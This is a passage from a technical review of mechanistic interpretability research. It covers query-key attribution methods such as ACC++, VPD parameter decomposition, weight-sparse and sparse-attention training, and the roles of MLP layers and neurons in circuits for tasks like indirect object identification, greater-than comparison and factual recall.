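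Franco and Crovella applied SVD to the later head's QK matrix, which in GPT-2 small turns each attention score into a sum of 64 terms. They counted the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. For example, if the terms are 4, 2, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, the last four add up to −0.2 and count as noise, which leaves 4 and 2 as the signal. On IOI sentences, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. They then checked which earlier heads had written along the directions of the signal terms. This takes a single run of the model with no ablation, so self-repair can't distort the result.

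A large term in an attention score isn't necessarily a cause of the attention pattern. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella therefore look for attention-causal communication, meaning low-dimensional signals that earlier components write, that a head reads, and that provably affect where it attends. Their criterion is that removing these signals would stop the head from attending to the token. To apply it, their method approximated attention with a linear function, so it included components that made no real difference.

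Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, fix this in a version called ACC++. For one head and one pair of tokens, it works as follows:

1. It splits the residual vector into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. It projects each output onto each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
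3. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the actual attention weight, after the softmax.
4. It removes candidates, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

It then repeats the procedure for every head that sent a signal, and so works backward through the model. For the IOI task, the resulting circuits were much smaller than those of the 2025 method:

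| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Because ACC++ removes candidate signals one after another, it can miss one of two signals when the head needs both. Removing the first already stops the head from attending to the token, so the second may never appear in the circuit. If either signal is enough to keep the head attending there, ACC++ has to remove both and so reports both.

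Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal based on the text where it was strongest. They count a signal as interpretable if its description fits those examples significantly better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a vague description can still pass. The share was also lowest in the largest model, so it may be lower still in models larger than these.

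### One head, different reasons

ACC++ traces a separate circuit for each prompt, so it can be used to check whether a single IOI circuit exists. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the other name. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording of the sentence.

Much of the difference in GPT-2 small involves name mover 9.9. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the signals match. When the indirect object comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong name, and 9.9 relies instead on more generic cues about parallel and repeated structure.

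The label "name mover" is correct in both cases, but it leaves out that the head finds the name in two different ways. The first signal resembles one that Kissane and colleagues found with an SAE, where the signal indicated which side of "and" a name was on. It is encouraging that two quite different methods point to a similar signal, though the descriptions come from a language model and are only suggestive.

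The same distinction between a head and its signals appeared across languages. Franco and colleagues traced IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through the multilingual model mGPT. The languages shared many components, but some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance, though this was based on only six pairs of languages.

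### Contrastive covariances

ACC++ assumes that a head's singular vectors line up with features, which *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* proves only under certain conditions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this assumption by comparing keys that match a query in one chosen respect with keys that don't:

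$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\bigr]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for large and −1 for small. If the colors match and the sizes are random, the average of $qk^\top$ has 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. If the colors differ, it has −1 in that corner. The difference, $\Delta C$, has a single nonzero entry, 2, which isolates color and shows that it takes up one dimension. In general, the SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the number of dimensions and their directions.

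In toy heads built around two known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions when the properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method became unreliable. Superposition can therefore occur within a single head's queries and keys.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick items of a requested category, such as fruits, out of a list. Each of the five main categories took up one dimension. When the researchers swapped this five-dimensional part of the keys between two items, much of the attention, but not all, moved from the right item to the wrong one. The heads must therefore also use something that the five dimensions don't capture.

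A second group of heads had to find which box holds an object, in prompts such as "the jam is in box Z". These heads used two signals. One records the order in which objects appear and took up two or three dimensions, while the other identifies the object and took up nine or ten. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. So one head can again attend to the same token for two reasons, but here each reason spans more than one dimension, whereas SAE features and most ACC++ signals are single directions.

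This affects how far anyone can simplify a head. Luger and colleagues warn that even a correctly chosen unit of attention may combine many dimensions. They think most units might need only two to six, while some may need nearly as many as a whole head. A ten-dimensional signal is already hard to describe, except by naming the property researchers had in mind when they chose the examples. The contrastive covariance method always depends on that choice, so it can test a hypothesis about a head but can't reveal a signal nobody thought to look for.

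### Competition, position and error

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on every other position's score. If "Sue" scores 4.5 after scaling and the only other candidate scores 1.5, "Sue" gets about 95% of the attention. If the other candidate's score rises to 4.5, its share rises to 50% and the share for "Sue" drops to 50%, although nothing in the list of feature pairs for "Sue" has changed. A feature pair that adds 3 to every position's score looks important in each list but has no effect on the attention pattern.

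Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have to search by hand for the ones that reduce attention. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Their tool would miss this kind of rule because it examines one pair of tokens at a time. ACC++ handles it better because it recalculates the attention over all positions each time it removes a signal.

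Rotary position encoding causes a different difficulty, because it makes the weight between two features change with the distance between their tokens. A pair of features may raise the attention score when their tokens are three positions apart but not when they are thirty apart. Kamath and colleagues present their formula for attention without this rotation and expect it to extend to other designs. Franco and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that they can apply the rotation to the token vectors first and keep one QK matrix per head. This makes the decomposition exact, but a description of a signal still has to mention distance if distance affects the match.

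The error terms are harder to deal with, because errors on the two sides compound. If features account for 80% of what a head reads in the query and 80% of what it reads in the key, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score. In the World War II example, error terms hid most of the earlier steps that produced the "correct answer" feature, so the explanation stops at that feature. ACC++ has no reconstruction error, since it works with the model's actual components, but its traces stop when a signal comes from an MLP layer, because it doesn't trace what caused that layer to write the signal.

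## Can the weights be divided along other lines?

Heads are one way of dividing up a layer's weights. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer stack into one large matrix, which the architecture cuts into equal blocks, one per head. Parameter decomposition tries to split the model's own weights along different lines, into small pieces that each group together what the model needs on the same inputs. SAEs and transcoders instead learn new parts that approximate what the weights produce.

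The method developed furthest on language models is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

### How VPD chooses its pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a leftover:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

The leftover $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. As in SVD, each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

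This freedom means that every matrix has endlessly many decompositions, and training has to choose one. A separate network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at each token position. An importance of 1 means the piece has to stay. An importance of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the predictions unchanged. Training adjusts the pieces and their importances together, using five losses:

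1. The first measures how much the predictions change after the removal of random amounts of the unimportant pieces.
2. The second measures the same change when a search picks the amounts that do the most damage. This is the adversarial part.
3. The third grows with the number of important pieces at each position.
4. The fourth adds a charge for pieces that are important on many tokens, which discourages packing unrelated jobs into one piece.
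5. The fifth grows with the size of the leftover.

The second loss makes VPD stricter than most ablation tests. Suppose one piece raises the score of "Mary" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a circuit that omits both would still pass a test that removes everything outside it. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so VPD has to count both as important. This rules out shortcuts like the one in the smaller IOI circuit, which left out helpful and harmful heads together.

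The rule also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because turning on several "unimportant" copies at once would make the output too large. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders given more features used nearly all of them.

### Pairs of pieces

A query piece reads one direction from the residual stream but writes a separate block of numbers, $u^h$, for each head $h$. A key piece does the same. Multiplying the two sums together gives

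$$W^h_{QK} = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} \bigl(u^h_{Q,c} \cdot u^h_{K,c'}\bigr)\, v_{Q,c}\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

Each pair of pieces is a matching rule that directs attention from tokens with one property to tokens with another. All heads in the layer share the same rules, and the number in parentheses sets how strongly each head applies each one. With rotary position encoding, this number also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

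In the "Ann hurt herself" example, both heads form the same query from the pronoun, but the first head's keys mark names and the second's mark verbs. One query piece therefore covers both heads, and two key pieces tell them apart:

| Rule | Strength in the first head | Strength in the second head |
|---|---|---|
| From pronoun to name | 2.08 | 0 |
| From pronoun to verb | 0 | 2.08 |

The query piece spans both heads even though they attend to different things, so spanning multiple heads doesn't by itself show that those heads share a function.

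### Three behaviors in one layer

The researchers applied VPD to a 67-million-parameter model they had trained themselves, which has four layers of six heads. The decomposition has 9,972 live pieces, meaning those that are noticeably important at least once. On average, 205 of them are important at any one position. The second layer's attention has only 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces, although its queries and keys have 768 dimensions each. At most 720 query-key pairs therefore describe where its six heads attend, apart from the leftover's contribution.

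*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines three attention behaviors in this layer:

| Behavior | Query piece responds to | Key piece responds to | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent tokens | Almost every token | Almost every token | Most of the six heads |
| Attending to syntax boundaries | Almost every token (the same piece) | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some words such as "and" | Almost every head, at different distances |
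| Detecting "it is" and "there is" | Linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "It" for one piece; "there", "here" and "it" for another | Mainly head 1.3, with some in 1.5 |

Head 1.1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention on the token just before. Other heads in the layer also favor recent tokens, and in most of them the same pair of pieces raises the score at short distances. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%.

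When the researchers ablated this query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference. The query piece also belongs to other pairs, including the one for syntax boundaries, so this result alone doesn't establish that the pair is responsible. But on individual prompts, subtracting only this pair's contribution to the scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. Together, the tests are good evidence that one pair of pieces controls where several heads attend. They measure attention, so they don't show what the model does with the information it collects.

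These heads are better described as doing similar jobs than as computing something visible only in their sum. Each head's own attention pattern shows that it looks at recent tokens. The heads also seem to collect different information, since their OV circuits read from directions that overlap about as much as random directions or less, and write to largely different directions. The behavior therefore does not meet Luger and colleagues' standard for attention superposition, which requires behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head.

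Even the shared rule might be partly an artifact of the method. A query piece that is active on nearly every token gives each head a query with a fixed direction, but the piece's six blocks could hold six unrelated queries. VPD would tend to merge them because one piece adds less to the losses than six. The better evidence for a common rule is that the pair favors short distances in most of the heads.

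The syntax-boundary behavior varies more across heads. Head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and head 1.1 mostly increases a boundary token's attention to itself. The decomposition helps here in a different way, by separating two things head 1.1 does. The evidence comes from the weights and from attention scores on example texts, without an ablation like the one for recent tokens.

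The detector for "it is" and "there is" fits a head-based description fairly well, because most of it sits in head 1.3. The detector's query piece also responds to the verb in "she is", but it is usually unimportant there because no key matches it. The two key pieces overlap, with one responding to "it" and the other most strongly to "there". Neither tracks grammar precisely, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

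No query or key piece in this layer has all its weight in one head, but the researchers call this only weak evidence that almost every attention computation spans several heads. A query piece and a key piece can both have weight in a head where the pair has no effect. If their blocks in that head are (3, 0) and (0, 3), for example, both have a length of 3, but their dot product is zero. Also, none of VPD's five losses rewards keeping a piece out of heads where it isn't needed.

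### What the pieces leave out

The pieces and the leftover add up to the original weights exactly, but an explanation that uses only the important pieces does not reproduce the model so well:

| What stays in the model | Prediction loss | Share of the original training compute needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
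| Only the important pieces, with various cutoffs | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The figure of 2.72 shows that the leftover matters little, but it uses all the pieces at once. The last row is for the short explanation, which has about 205 pieces per position and predicts text about as well as the model did a tenth of the way through training.

The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging removals runs longer. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, but they don't aim for complete robustness because a long enough search can exploit random noise in weights the model isn't really using.

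A single prediction shows how much this affects the size of an explanation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough to raise that to 0.895. They form two pathways. One carries femaleness forward from "princess" through attention in the last layer, and the other responds to "lost" by predicting a pronoun. This account is short and plausible, but keeping a damaging selection of other pieces alongside the six reduces the probability to under 0.0005. When the researchers required the explanation to withstand such selections, it grew to 150 pieces, and the most damaging selection they found still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out whatever normally keeps other pathways from overriding it.

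It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2 2B. They showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20% of the time, the same as guessing. In the 67-million-parameter model, Goodfire's pieces had done about as well as transcoder features on a similar test, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues count a piece as active whenever its importance is above zero, which may explain part of the difference.

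Their own method scored 62% on the same matrix. It trains an SAE-like dictionary alongside the pieces and uses each piece only when its matching feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to travel back from the model's final predictions. This made it practical to decompose a matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model, though they decomposed only one.

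When Cao and colleagues applied the method to the IOI task, they found pieces for known functions inside known heads. A duplicate-name piece in head 3.0 and an induction piece in head 5.5 both feed the S-inhibition mechanism in head 8.6. They were looking for a circuit whose heads Wang and colleagues had already identified, so we can't infer from this result how often pieces cross head boundaries. It does show that dividing the weights can add detail to a head-based explanation without contradicting it.

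### Training with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a model whose parts are easier to understand, instead of taking apart a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

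Sparse weights make units smaller than a head meaningful. Remixing the dimensions inside a head is harmless in an ordinary model, but in a sparse model it would generally make many zero weights nonzero, so the sparsity constraint favors particular dimensions. Gao and colleagues therefore build circuits from individual neurons, residual stream dimensions, and the query, key and value dimensions of a head, which they call channels.

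They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The string-closing circuit uses one attention head:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One marks that it is there, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
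2. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

The head needs only one query-key channel and one value channel for this. In a second task, closing nested lists, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and another detects whether the average is high enough to require two closing brackets. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and cause errors. It did, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of heads have led to a prediction that held in a different model.

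There is less evidence about whether sparse training gives each head a single job. Gao and colleagues used heads only 16 dimensions wide and report, anecdotally, that narrow heads do fewer unrelated things. Only some parts of the string-closing circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some support at the level of individual weights, since it could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one in sparse models but not in ordinary ones.

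The small circuits may also be less faithful than they look. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But in one circuit for choosing "he" or "she", the search discarded everything that determines where the attention head attends. In the full model, the head attends from the last word to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every word, yet the circuit still gets the right answer because the remaining value channels respond almost only to names. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the head's attention pattern doesn't matter.

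The post also describes a search for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model has no reason to have learned this, yet a circuit of about 30 parts did it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the real pronoun task. These experiments replaced discarded parts with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be more faithful. This is a problem with how the search selects circuits, so it doesn't show that sparse training fails. The six-piece explanation of "her" has a similar problem, and a commenter on the post suggests VPD's remedy, which is to remove subsets of parts chosen at random or chosen to cause damage.

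A more basic obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to close a string with the other mark. The method worked less well on a second task.

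### Training with sparse attention

Draye and colleagues made attention sparse and left the weights dense. This takes much less compute because it only requires further training of an existing model. They did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its attention connections, while its prediction loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed largely the same.

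Their gates change what a head can do. Each gate $G_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1 and multiplies the attention weight after the softmax:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

With these gates, a head that isn't needed can close all of them and write nothing, which an ordinary head can't do. In the retrained GPT-2, a head has far fewer than one open gate per token on average, so most heads write nothing most of the time. This makes it much easier to tell which heads the model uses on a given input.

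On a task that involved copying a letter from a repeated string, nine heads of the retrained GPT-2 accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, whereas the original needed 61. The nine also had cleaner induction patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier position. Across all the tasks and both models, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections after retraining.

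The smaller reduction in heads suggests that much of the simplification happened within heads, as each one kept fewer connections. This makes it easier to describe where a head attends, but the gates don't limit what it writes. A head that rarely acts can still do several unrelated jobs, and Draye and colleagues didn't test whether each head had only one. They suggest combining their method with sparse weights, which would also restrict what a head reads and writes.

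## How much of the work do MLP layers do?

In the weight-sparse model's string-closing circuit, the attention head only copies what two MLP neurons have already computed. An explanation that named only the head would be accurate but would leave out how the model detects the quotation mark.

MLP layers hold most of a transformer's weights. If the residual stream of a model like GPT-2 has $d$ dimensions, the attention matrices in each layer contain $4d^2$ weights and the MLP matrices contain $8d^2$. A neuron in an MLP layer can also respond to a combination of signals, whereas a head with a fixed attention pattern only adds up what it reads. Suppose one head brings a signal for "Texas" to the last position and another brings a signal for "capital", each with a strength of 1. A neuron that adds the two, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero is active only when both are present, and it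 could then raise the score of "Austin". An explanation that included only the two heads would leave out how the model got from these signals to the answer.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found a similar division of labor in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. If $YY$ stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of answer $y$, the model's score is

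$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 such sentences, where 100% would mean that it gave all its probability to valid years.

To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with sentences whose start year ended in 01. Given such a sentence, a component that normally favors years after 32 favors years after 01 instead. The last four MLP layers, 8 to 11, and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the output. Working backward from the MLP layers, the researchers added six more heads, including the induction heads 5.1 and 5.5. The score was 72.7% when only this circuit received the original sentences, and −36.6% when everything except the circuit received them, meaning that the model then favored years that were too early.

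The heads in the circuit attend from the last position to the start year. In the sample outputs that Hanna and colleagues projected onto the vocabulary, the token that the heads promoted most was the start year itself. But "32" is a wrong answer here. Someone who looked only at the heads' direct effects would conclude that they copy a number and slightly hurt the model's performance. The comparison happens in the MLP layers:

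| MLP layer | What its output directly promotes | Drop after patching its direct route | Drop after patching its routes through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No greater-than pattern | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after it | Not reported | No later layers |

Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 separately. Most made almost no difference, and none of the important ones computed "greater than" alone. A neuron can't do this because it always writes the same pattern of scores and only the strength changes, while the right pattern depends on the start year. Two neurons can do better. Suppose the possible answers are 20, 40, 60 and 80:

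| | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, active for both start years | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second neuron, active only if the start year is 30 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum if the start year is 30 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum if the start year is 50 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

In GPT-2 small, the ten most important neurons in layer 10 together produced a rough version of the comparison, and adding more neurons made it sharper. As with some tasks shared among heads, the comparison appears only when the neurons' contributions are added together. Explaining behavior with neurons instead of heads therefore doesn't guarantee that each unit has a function anyone can describe.

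It is also unclear how the MLP layers read the year. The heads' output vectors are neatly ordered by year, but removing the dimensions that show this order barely changed the model's performance. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from these outputs still left a score of 64.7%. The MLP layers may use the year in a nonlinear form or get it through another path in the model.

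The circuit also works for some other sentences, such as those about price ranges, but GPT-2 small sometimes uses it when it shouldn't. If a prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a later year. The heads copy the right number, but the MLP layers apply the wrong comparison. A circuit diagram with only heads wouldn't show where this error comes from.

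### Recalling facts

In the greater-than circuit, heads deliver a number and MLP layers then compute with it. Factual recall often works in the opposite order. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". It used GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, with about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each.

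They first stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", across several neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, so important information about the subject must move to the last position in those layers.

To see what the model had stored at the subject's last token by that point, they projected the residual vector onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at a time at this position reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

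Later attention layers usually pick out the answer. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote to the last position a vector whose top token was the model's final answer. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before extraction, so the heads do more than copy the highest-ranked token. But they depend on the earlier enrichment, because the extraction rate fell by up to 50% when Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an earlier version of the subject's vector.

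Much of the information needed to answer this prompt came from MLP layers, so an account that only describes a head attending to "Beats Music" and writing "Apple" could mislead readers into thinking the head stores the fact. In some cases, however, a head does seem to store the fact. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's OV weights directly mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. This test applied the weights to raw token embeddings, which only approximate the head's normal inputs. Even so, the result is evidence against a strict division in which MLP layers store facts and heads only move them.

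Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the last step more closely in Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts about ten kinds of fact. They used direct logit attribution but also divided each head's effect by the tokens it came from. This separated four contributions to the score of the right answer, here illustrated with "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| Source | What it promotes | Average share of the answer's score |
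|---|---|---|
| Subject heads, which read from "The Colosseum" | Facts about the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome" | 18% |
| Relation heads, which read from "is in the country of" | Many countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads, which read from both | Both kinds of token | 27% |
| MLP layers at the last position | Many countries | 30% |

These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. Suppose the subject heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads and MLP layers together add 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then scores highest, with 4, although neither contribution alone could have decided the answer. Unlike in the "Austin" example, no neuron has to detect the combination. Some subject heads don't depend on the question at all. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still promotes "basketball".

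The 30% figure understates how much the MLP layers contribute to recall. It covers only their direct effect at the last position, whereas the subject heads' 18% may depend on information that earlier MLP layers wrote at "The Colosseum". The MLP layers' importance relative to the heads also varies with the type of fact. Removing the MLP layers' direct contribution increased the loss on questions about sports by 483%, more than removing any of the three groups of heads. On questions about countries, removing the relation heads increased the loss the most, by 710%, compared with 207% for the MLP layers.

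Measuring only the difference between two answers' scores can hide these MLP contributions. If the MLP layers raise the scores for "Italy" and "Spain" equally, the difference doesn't change. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the IOI study has this limitation, since it measured only the difference between two names' scores.

The account also varies between models. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, some relation heads promote the right answer over others of its type, because earlier heads have already copied information about the subject to the words that state the relation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a bigger difference: GPT-style models fit the earlier account, but in models based on Qwen, knocking out early attention layers damaged recall most. The paper concludes that recall is concentrated in these attention layers, though it doesn't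 establish why the models differ. One of its hypotheses involves how the models split subjects into tokens. If a name consists of several tokens, attention has to combine them before an MLP layer can recognize the name. Early attention could therefore be essential for recall even if it doesn't store the fact.

The more recent *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) keeps the main division between heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which both combine features and recall facts. This is a reasonable summary for many models, but the OV weights in GPT-2 and the results from Qwen suggest that it doesn't hold for all models.

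### Circuits built from neurons

If MLP layers do so much of the computing, researchers could build circuits from neurons. Many had avoided this because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage, often by using the dimensions of an MLP layer's final output instead of the neurons' own activations. There is no reason to expect those output dimensions to align with features. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

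The remaining gap between neurons and SAE features came from the method of scoring them. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which works like this:

1. It runs the model on a prompt and fixes the attention patterns, the normalization divisors and the curved part of each neuron's activation function at their current values.
2. In this simplified model, it calculates how much the output score $m$ would change with each neuron's activation $a$.
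3. It multiplies that rate by the difference between $a$ and the neuron's activation $a'$ on a contrasting prompt:

$$\text{attribution} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If there is no contrasting prompt, $a'$ is zero. RelP also corrects for double counting, because each neuron in Llama multiplies two values computed from the same input. If these are $3x$ and $4x$, their product is $12x^2$. At $x = 1$ the product is 12 but its gradient is 24, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives twice the right total. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication.

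Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does", not "do". They chose the highest-scoring neurons using 300 pairs of prompts per task and tested them on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the rest with their averages was enough to reproduce the model's preference between the two verb forms almost perfectly, and removing those 200 almost eliminated it. Circuits of SAE features performed about as well at the same size, and experiments with two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

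This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits, at least for agreement. But the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. The test replaced only MLP neurons, so all 1,024 attention heads kept working normally and could move whatever information the neurons relied on.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the circuit's 257 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its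 capital. These interventions support the labels of the tested neurons, but most of the 257 remain unexplained.

Another case study covered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, at least one neuron's attribution reliably distinguished sums with that digit from the rest. The existing automatic descriptions of these neurons, which were based on ordinary text, often missed their role in addition. For example, one neuron that tracks answers ending in 7 was described as responding to years in texts on US presidents.

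*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that features closely matching a single neuron account for more than half of all transcoder activity in the later layers of several models. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are about as coherent as those of a transcoder feature, but neurons are harder to interpret at weaker activations. Some very specific features also have no close match among the neurons. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

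A circuit with hundreds of neurons is too large for most people to read, so researchers have started to automate the grouping of its parts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a language model to group the parts using their descriptions. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals that required an intermediate step, the model found a group for that step, such as "Texas". Grouping makes the graphs easier to read, but it can't recover anything they leave out.

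### Where did the heads go?

Neuron circuits leave out the heads. In *ADAG* (2026), an automated version of the method from the same researchers, the graph contains only input tokens, MLP neurons and output scores. One position can affect another only through attention, so the edges between positions include the heads' effects without identifying the heads. Like the feature graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), these graphs also treat attention patterns as constants. They can show what information the model used but, as with "Aunt Sally", not why a head attended to one position rather than another.

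The antonym case study by Arora and colleagues may be an example of this problem. They asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages and found neurons for the language, the word's meaning and general properties such as temperature. They found no neuron that represented "opposite" across all the prompts. Several neurons could represent it together. But when Kamath and colleagues traced a similar prompt in Claude Haiku 3.5, features for "opposite" influenced where heads attended. A graph with fixed attention patterns would leave out that influence even if the neurons responsible were active.

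To put the heads back into such a graph, Draye and colleagues calculate the total effect of each edge between two features and subtract the effect of every path that avoids a chosen head. If the total is 1.0 and the other paths account for 0.7, the head carries 0.3. They used this method to count the heads between "large" and "small" in GPT-2. The calculation identifies the heads that moved the information, but explaining why they attended to "large" still requires a method such as QK attribution.

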